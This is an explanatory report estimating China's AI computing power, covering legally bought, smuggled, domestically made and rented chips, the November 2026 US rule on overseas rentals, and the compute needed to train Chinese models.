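ChinaTalk converted the estimated sales of each openly sold chip model into H100-equivalents. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, for example, which equal 224,000 H100s. H20s account for nearly half of the legal purchases, and the H800s that Nvidia sold in 2023 account for another quarter. The range is narrow because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that publish their revenue. The count ends before the H200 deliveries of summer 2026.

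ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the smuggled and rented chips. A program picks a random value for each unknown quantity, such as the size of a data centre, from a range the analyst considers plausible, then calculates the total. It repeats this 200,000 times, and the spread of the results becomes the estimate's range. The answer depends heavily on the ranges the analyst chooses. ChinaTalk's median for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth billions of dollars.

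ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total looks too wide. The lower ends of the four ranges add up to about 1.75 million and the upper ends to 4.8 million, which is almost exactly the range it gives. The true figure would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to square each estimate's distance from the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a range of roughly 2.2 million to 4.0 million. But the errors may be related, and a simulation doesn't account for supply routes its author doesn't know about, so some extra width is sensible.

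Two other figures suggest the total is at least plausible. A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, independently estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Both methods are so uncertain that the close match is partly luck.

The other figure comes from a Chinese government speech that a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out. It put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If this refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese government counts usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, excluding the rented ones, is 1.8 million. Officials may not have counted all the smuggled chips, which would explain some of the difference.

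### Why 5% and an eighth can both be right

China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, according to ChinaTalk's total. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and Google owned about a quarter.

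Epoch counted Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers had bought legally. It left out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips made by China's smaller chipmakers. Adding ChinaTalk's figures step by step accounts for the difference between the two shares.

| What the count includes | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia and AMD purchases and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
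| The above and other Chinese chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| The above and smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The above and chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch's estimate, and the last is slightly more than the one-eighth that ChinaTalk mentions. The world total stays almost the same from row to row because Nvidia sold the smuggled and rented chips to somebody, so the 20 million already includes them. A smuggled H100 now in Shenzhen probably appears in ownership data as the property of a company in Malaysia or Singapore.

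The number of chips a laboratory owns is a poor measure of the computing power it can use, in the United States as well as China. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Access to rented chips is easier to lose, though, and a Chinese company that depends on a data centre in Johor has to worry about the American rule of November 2026.

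A newer estimate counts chips by the country they are in, whoever owns them. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of them in the United States and about 10% in China, including those China makes itself. This is close to the 9% in the third row of the table, which also covers everything inside China. That row rises to 10% if Epoch's higher estimate of smuggling replaces ChinaTalk's.

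China has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of their computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the chips by number. This means the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Epoch attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chips and to the export controls.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

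ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the computing power inside China and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, they would be more than half of China's.

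Epoch estimated the quantity in two ways. The first used indictments and press investigations into chips that had gone missing outside China. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two of the cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power.

The Supermicro case is the larger one. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion to a front company. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May of 2025, and other passages suggest that most of the rest did too. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the chips reached China.

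Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in a warehouse, or in a data centre Nvidia did not inspect.

Epoch then had to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This guess is the main reason for the wide range. The known cases add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were genuine, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.8 million at 10%. Epoch's median estimate from this method is 530,000, after discounting for allegations that may be false and chips that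 may never have reached China.

The second method is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters can talk to the sellers. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024. The *Financial Times* reported sales of over $1 billion in about three months of 2025, while the US government was blocking the H20. Multiplying the number of sellers by a plausible volume for each gives a median estimate of 700,000. Epoch combined the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the method based on specific cases.

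Epoch and ChinaTalk disagree more about the type of chips smuggled into China than about the number. Epoch estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and ChinaTalk estimates 378,000. But Epoch assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100. The evidence favours Epoch's assumption, since the *Financial Times* described the Blackwell B200 as the most sought-after model on the Chinese market, and the Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants diverted B200s from April 2025.

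CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which provided the model for both estimates, concluded in 2025 that smuggling was significantly undermining US policy. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips. Epoch's figures imply that three times as much computing power was smuggled in 2025 as in 2024. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) equates more than 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. However, the chips would be spread among many holders, and Nvidia does not repair smuggled hardware.

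### Evidence since the summer of 2026

Trade statistics have since strengthened the case that smuggling is large. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case.

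Smuggling is a likely explanation for the gap, but there are also innocent ones. Customs offices often record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by their next destination. If a Malaysian factory ships a server to Hong Kong and a trader sends it on to Shenzhen, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. The finding is better read as support for the scale of Epoch's estimate than as an amount to add to it, because some of the same chips may be in the known cases.

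C4ADS, a non-profit in Washington that investigates illicit trade, also published a study in September. It searched six months of government records and counted only chips named explicitly in Chinese government documents and trade data. C4ADS (2026) says that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips". This is very likely, because few buyers of smuggled chips would name them in an official document.

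The highest figure comes from the chip research company SemiAnalysis. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Blackwell chips do more work per watt, so if all the chips were Blackwell B200s at about 2 kilowatts each, the same power would run the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

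That estimate is far above Epoch's median, though it includes most of 2026. SemiAnalysis bases it partly on private sources and sells the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the whole calculation. Its public evidence comes from customs records. The average server that reached China from Malaysia or Indonesia cost between $350,000 and $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server but about right for one with eight top AI chips. Prices rose steeply in 2026. SemiAnalysis puts the trade in these records at $11 billion or more for the year. That would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro ratio, nearly as many as Epoch's median for all earlier smuggling. Some of the $11 billion must be ordinary servers, so this is an upper limit for the part of the trade that appears in the records.

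Nvidia long denied that the diversion of its chips to China was a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly told Congress in March 2025 that there was no evidence of it. Members of Congress questioned Huang behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*, quotes Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who took part, as saying that Huang now agreed under oath that some chips had been diverted.

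Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any Nvidia hardware. A few days earlier, Bloomberg had linked the company to a data centre campus in China that, according to regulatory filings, houses smuggled Nvidia hardware. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happened but doesn't improve the estimates of how much.

Seizures are tiny by comparison. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one that made international news in October. At $400,000 per server, the shipment would have contained about 30 servers, with roughly a thousandth of the computing power in Epoch's median estimate.

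### Chips made in China

Chinese companies supply about half of the computing power inside the country, by ChinaTalk's count. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that half, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head comes next with 70,500 H100-equivalents, followed by Cambricon with about 44,000. These figures are more reliable than those for smuggling but still uncertain. A reported 200,000 Huawei chips in 2024 and Epoch's estimate of 800,000 in 2025 add up to one million, a fifth less than ChinaTalk's total for the company.

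Many of these chips were designed in China but largely made elsewhere. An AI chip consists of one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory packaged beside them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made over 2 million Ascend dies for companies that turned out to be fronts for Huawei. The 910B contains one such die and the 910C two, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's figures would need about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have made nearly all of them, although defects would have ruined some. When investigators took apart a 910C, they found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

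TSMC has stopped this supply, and Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Export controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon and come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML. In a study of Huawei updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

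SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. The simplest model of the yield, the share of dies that work, is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Reports in 2025 put SMIC's yield below 50%, against about 90% at TSMC. Suppose that 40% of dies work when each has an area of 665 square millimetres, the size in the 910C. With the same density of defects, a die of 400 square millimetres would have a yield of 0.4^(400/665), or 58%. SMIC could also fit more of the smaller dies on each wafer, the disc of silicon on which it prints them.

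Huawei made this change for the Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. The change made the 950 slower than the older 910C. The 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022, while the 910C has about three-quarters.

### Memory as the bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei's production more than logic dies do. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity, and US controls restrict foreign supplies. Huawei built up a large stock, some of it smuggled, before and after those controls began, but Epoch expects it to run out in 2026.

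The shortage has shaped what Huawei makes. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, which matches a report in the *Wall Street Journal*:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory that is not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

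Chinese factories can thus supply HBM for only about one in six of the chips. Half of the year's output uses no HBM. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, half as fast as the 910C. Huawei designed it for processing users' prompts, because memory speed matters less there than when the model writes its answer.

Huawei's chips add up to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The 1.07 million 950-series chips, at half an H100 each, make up about 540,000 of these, and the 430,000 older chips, at about 0.77 each, make up 330,000. Nvidia will produce an estimated 5.9 million chips in the same year, and because they are much faster, they amount to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch thinks even the most favourable assumptions would raise it only to 6%.

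Huawei's position may get worse before it improves. If memory limits production, Nvidia's lead is its advantage in memory supply multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as China can make in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, but to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from nearly three. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives 99, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it relied on Chinese HBM alone. If it also had smuggled memory equal to ten times the Chinese supply, it would reach about 11%.

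These forecasts depend on Nvidia keeping to its plans and on how fast CXMT expands, which is hard for outsiders to judge. They also measure output by arithmetic speed, which understates how well Huawei's chips do some kinds of work. Epoch assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but both provide the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also joins 384 chips into one tightly connected system, whereas Nvidia's standard rack holds 72.

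Software, however, reduces the computing power China gets from its own chips. Huawei's alternative to CUDA is newer and less reliable, so programs run further below the chip's rated speed. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C achieved about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with about 77% on paper. If all Chinese chips fell short by the same proportion, ChinaTalk's 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents would shrink to about 700,000. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

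### How domestic chips can lead the Chinese market

Chinese suppliers look stronger when measured by market share. They had about 41% of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, and *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that they had passed half by July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that foreign suppliers will almost disappear from that market.

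A company can lead the Chinese market and still make very few chips by world standards, because China's legal market is small. ChinaTalk's 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents are

- 66% of the chips that China has obtained legally,
- 50% of all those inside the country, including smuggled ones,
- 32% of everything Chinese companies can use, including rented chips,
- 4.5% of the world total.

Chinese chipmakers' market share also rises when foreign competitors sell less. If Chinese and foreign companies each sell a million chips one year, and foreign sales fall to 250,000 the next while Chinese sales stay the same, the Chinese share rises from 50% to 80%. This is part of the reason Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power in 2025. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April, and after it relented, the Chinese government discouraged purchases. Chinese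 production also grew, so the controls don't fully explain the rise.

Market researchers may count chips or revenue instead of computing power, which changes the result again. A unit count gives a 950PR the same weight as an H200, which has twice the arithmetic speed. Sales figures do not show how buyers use the chips. ByteDance and Tencent have said they would use Huawei chips to run models and keep Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

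### The stock at the end of 2026

ChinaTalk's figures describe roughly the end of 2025, and the stock of computing power in both China and the world has grown quickly since. Huawei's production for 2026 would almost double China's stock of domestic chips. Legal imports are harder to estimate. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October would have added perhaps 80,000 H200s. If the report of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is right, China received more computing power from H200s in a few months than from all its legal purchases between 2020 and 2025. The 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards on order would add the equivalent of another 450,000 H200s if they are all delivered and each is as fast as an H20.

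Excluding those cards, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025 would have grown to between 2.8 and 3.9 million. The lower figure includes Huawei's output and 80,000 H200s but no new smuggling. The higher figure includes all 600,000 H200s and smuggling on the scale SemiAnalysis infers from trade data. Neither includes the 2026 output of China's smaller chipmakers, which could add a few hundred thousand.

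Computing power has grown faster in the rest of the world than in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that global capacity increased 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents become 52 million, and China's share falls from 9% to between 5% and 8%. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google's own chips, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. The United States took 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022. Chinese laboratories have more chips than a year ago, perhaps twice as many, but their American competitors have pulled further ahead.

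## Renting chips outside China, and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent the Nvidia chips that US rules stopped it from buying, as long as the chips stayed outside China. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI systems for finance and science on about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). According to ChinaTalk, rented chips are the largest single source of computing power available to Chinese companies, providing more than a third of the total.

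### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply when a chip moves. A customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Malaysia uses it over the internet while the chip stays there. For nearly twenty years, the US government has not treated this as an export, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a legal commentary from Mondaq.

The chip supplier usually broke no rule either. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent could generally import Nvidia's best chips without a licence and rent them to anyone. Tan points out that BIS could have restricted foreign data centres through conditions on chip exports but had chosen not to.

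Renting inside the United States was legal too, because selling a chip to an American company, or to the American subsidiary of a foreign one, is not an export. Much less is known about these rentals. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries because US intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the United States.

In 2025 BIS warned that giving Chinese customers access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. The warning was unlikely to affect a company renting chips to train a shopping assistant.

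The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS directly regulate remote use in both American and foreign data centres. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate must also approve it. The think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

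### How much Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, but the two ends of this range measure different things.

King reached the upper figure by starting with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million, and subtracting the chips that America's leading AI laboratories use left about 11 million. King then examined the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" in its sales data, which reduced the total to 9 million. Chinese companies could rent all 9 million only if they outbid every other customer in the world.

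The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King considers it close to the truth if the reports are accurate. It is better treated as a minimum because many rentals never become public, though it could be too high if some announced clusters turn out smaller than planned.

ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1.03 million is higher than King's lower figure, probably in large part because it allows for undiscovered rentals. The number of chips is fairly certain for some data centres, such as the one INF Tech uses. The largest uncertainty is over a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk knows least about the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking them for access.

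King writes that rented chips could be raising China's computing power by more than 60%. The 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would add that much if China had about 1.1 million of its own, which is roughly its total without smuggled chips. ChinaTalk puts the total for all chips inside the country at 1.8 million, which would make the increase 37%.

The delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre probably doesn't stop Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk thinks it might, but a reader of the article disagreed. Chips in a training run exchange data with each other constantly, but the engineers only need to send them code and check on progress, so a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have apparently relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. The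 same reader noted that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a more serious obstacle. The chips are also spread over many sites, so no laboratory could use a million of them for one model.

### Sales to subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company could also have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. BIS had required a licence for such sales since 17 November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another section of the regulations, and in May BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. Exporters were then unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell Blackwell chips to, for example, a Hangzhou company's Malaysian subsidiary.

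BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that they did. Crowell & Moring explain that BIS had stopped enforcing only the new requirements based on a chip's destination, and that the older requirement based on the buyer's headquarters remained in force. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using and servicing them until further notice.

The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes the guidance as extending the licence requirement, but BIS said it was confirming an existing one. If BIS is right, companies that sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence in the intervening year broke the law. Crowell & Moring advise companies that may have done so to consider reporting themselves.

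Nobody has published a reliable count of these sales. One industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad that year, but this is unconfirmed. If the number were 300,000 and all were Blackwell B200s, they would equal about 690,000 H100s, slightly more than King's figure for reported rentals. ChinaTalk's estimate includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so it may already count many of these chips.

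The guidance did not affect ordinary rentals. A Malaysian or Japanese company could still buy Blackwell chips and rent them all to ByteDance.

### What the November rule requires

BIS published an interim final rule on 19 November 2026 that restricts these rentals. Interim final rules apply before the public has commented, and this one took effect the same day. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then change the rule.

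The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips or servers for certain data centre uses, but it does not declare remote use to be an export. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers this hardware needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese.

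BIS anticipated several ways around this:

- An operator cannot divide a large cluster between two sites to stay below the limit. The rule adds together data centres that share resources and work as one system.
- The requirement also applies if a data centre changes its use. Suppose a Thai operator buys chips to serve local banks and later wants to rent them to Tencent. It needs a licence first, even if it got the chips second-hand.
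- Foreign goods with only a little American content are often exempt from the EAR, but a server that contains these chips is not.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption seems to cover only the country requirement. If so, Oracle could import chips into Malaysia for American customers without a licence but would still need one to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to ByteDance.

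Stan also reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, could benefit considerably, because choosing the next video for each user takes a lot of computing power.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker for one that has all the hardware it wants.

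The rule applies to exports, to re-exports between foreign countries and to transfers within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover a chip that an American company buys and uses in Virginia. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. Closing this gap would probably require the Remote Access Security Act.

### How much computing power the limit allows

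An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is equivalent to 333 of them. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Each rack has a TPP of about 2.6 million, so a fifth rack would exceed the limit.

The rentals reported in the news are far larger. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster* describes one planned in Malaysia, with 500 racks worth about $2.5 billion. A local company, Aolani Cloud, would own and operate the cluster, although it had only about $100 million in hardware at the time. The table uses an assumed TPP of 36,000 for every Blackwell chip.

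| Chinese customer | Location or provider | Blackwell chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 7 |
| ByteDance (under consideration) | Indonesia | 7,000 | 21 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 | 45 |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 | 108 |

The Malaysian cluster would also have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's default national limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) put the limit for most countries at 790 million TPP over three years, and ByteDance's 36,000 chips alone would come to about 1.3 billion.

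A laboratory that used 760 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, could perform

760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about 70% of the computation DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double the result without using more of the limit.

The rule limits how many chips Chinese customers can use at once but not how long they can use them. In a year, 760 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the 100-billion-weight model, which needs 6 × 10²⁴. But training it would take nearly eight months, and by then competitors with more chips would probably have released a better model.

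### What universities keep and large laboratories lose

Few university groups would come near the limit. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a company blog post, reports that Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on Amazon cloud servers with A100 and H100 chips, through an intermediary. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, that would pay for a server with eight H100s for seven weeks. Eight chips are about 1% of the limit, but they can do a lot of academic work. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 16 hours on such a server.

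An unusually well-funded group could use all 760 H100s allowed under the limit to train a 30-billion-weight model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens in two weeks.

Universities could still lose access, because the limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If a start-up were renting 755 H100s, a university renting eight more would push the operator over the limit. Operators may find it easier to refuse all Chinese customers than to track the total, much as the NeurIPS organisers initially excluded more institutions than sanctions law required. It is also unclear whether a public university is a "company" under the rule, and a cautious operator will assume that it is.

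A frontier laboratory loses the large clusters it needs to train its best models, unless BIS grants a licence. At the same efficiency, ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would do in about 20 hours what 760 H100s do in 90 days. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of making it harder for such companies to train advanced models on American chips.

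Large companies could keep some of their rented capacity by spreading it across many sites. A hundred unconnected data centres, each just under the limit, would provide the equivalent of 76,000 H100s. ByteDance could use them to answer users' questions or run many small experiments, because those tasks do not need to share a cluster. Training one large model across the sites would be slow, and connecting them to do so could make them "linked" under the rule. The rule therefore restricts large training runs much more than other uses.

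### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS can find a cluster of 36,000 chips fairly easily, because the cluster needs an enormous building and power supply. Its customers are harder to identify. Tan lists several ways they can hide, including using shell companies to conceal their owners, using private networks to disguise their location, and splitting training runs between providers.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centres serving companies in the restricted countries will have to identify their end users. Cloud companies are also technically able to monitor what customers run, but they generally say that they do not, partly for privacy. They may have to start monitoring if they rely on the exemption for recommendation systems, because the chips that run those systems can also train language models.

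BIS may not have enough staff for this work. Tan cites GAO findings that the agency already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware. It may also lack enthusiasm for the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to act, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of delaying action on Megaspeed, which rented chips to Chinese technology companies from data centres across Southeast Asia.

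BIS has some leverage over foreign governments. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. But *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five countries. A government that disputes its inclusion therefore has little evidence to rebut.

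### Objections and first responses

Companies have until January to object, and Morrison Foerster suggests they focus on the size of the limit and how BIS adds sites together. The firm also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators that relied on the old understanding have an interest in disputing any suggestion that they broke the law.

Tan set out the main commercial objection before the rule appeared. Foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips, because checking customers costs money and turning them away costs more. This is not an immediate danger, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for China, let alone Malaysia, but it will become more plausible if Chinese production grows.

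Another argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips is that it could help US intelligence. US law allows the government to collect foreigners' information from American cloud companies, so the government may learn something about Chinese AI work that runs on their servers. This argument hardly applies to a data centre that a Malaysian company owns.

The rule could also become part of the trade negotiations, because Beijing has a reason to ask for its suspension. When the United States extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, and the two governments then suspended both measures. The administration announced the November rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi.

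ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent do not appear to have said publicly how they will respond. They have little time to replace the largest clusters before the February deadline, and many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved chips for five to seven years. If an operator cannot get a licence, it and its customers will have to settle who pays for the rest of the contract.

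## What Chinese laboratories can train, and what scarcity costs them

About 3,200 H100s could train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the strongest Chinese open models of early 2026, in three months. Chinese companies could already use roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for hundreds of such runs. But those chips are divided among many companies, which also need them for experiments and serving customers. The largest American training runs take about fifty times as much computation as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

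### The arithmetic of a training run

The six operations per weight in the usual estimate of training compute consist of two to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the weight. Most large Chinese models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the model. Only these active weights count:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

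DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek reported doing this in under two months on 2,048 H800s.

V4-Pro is among the largest Chinese models with enough published detail for the same calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. If V4-Pro used all its weights for every token, the run would have taken 33 times as much computation.

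Moonshot's models have grown too. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's download page for K2's successor, lists 104 billion active weights. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the run took about as much computation as V4-Pro's. If it used 33 trillion tokens, as V4-Pro did, the run took about twice as much.

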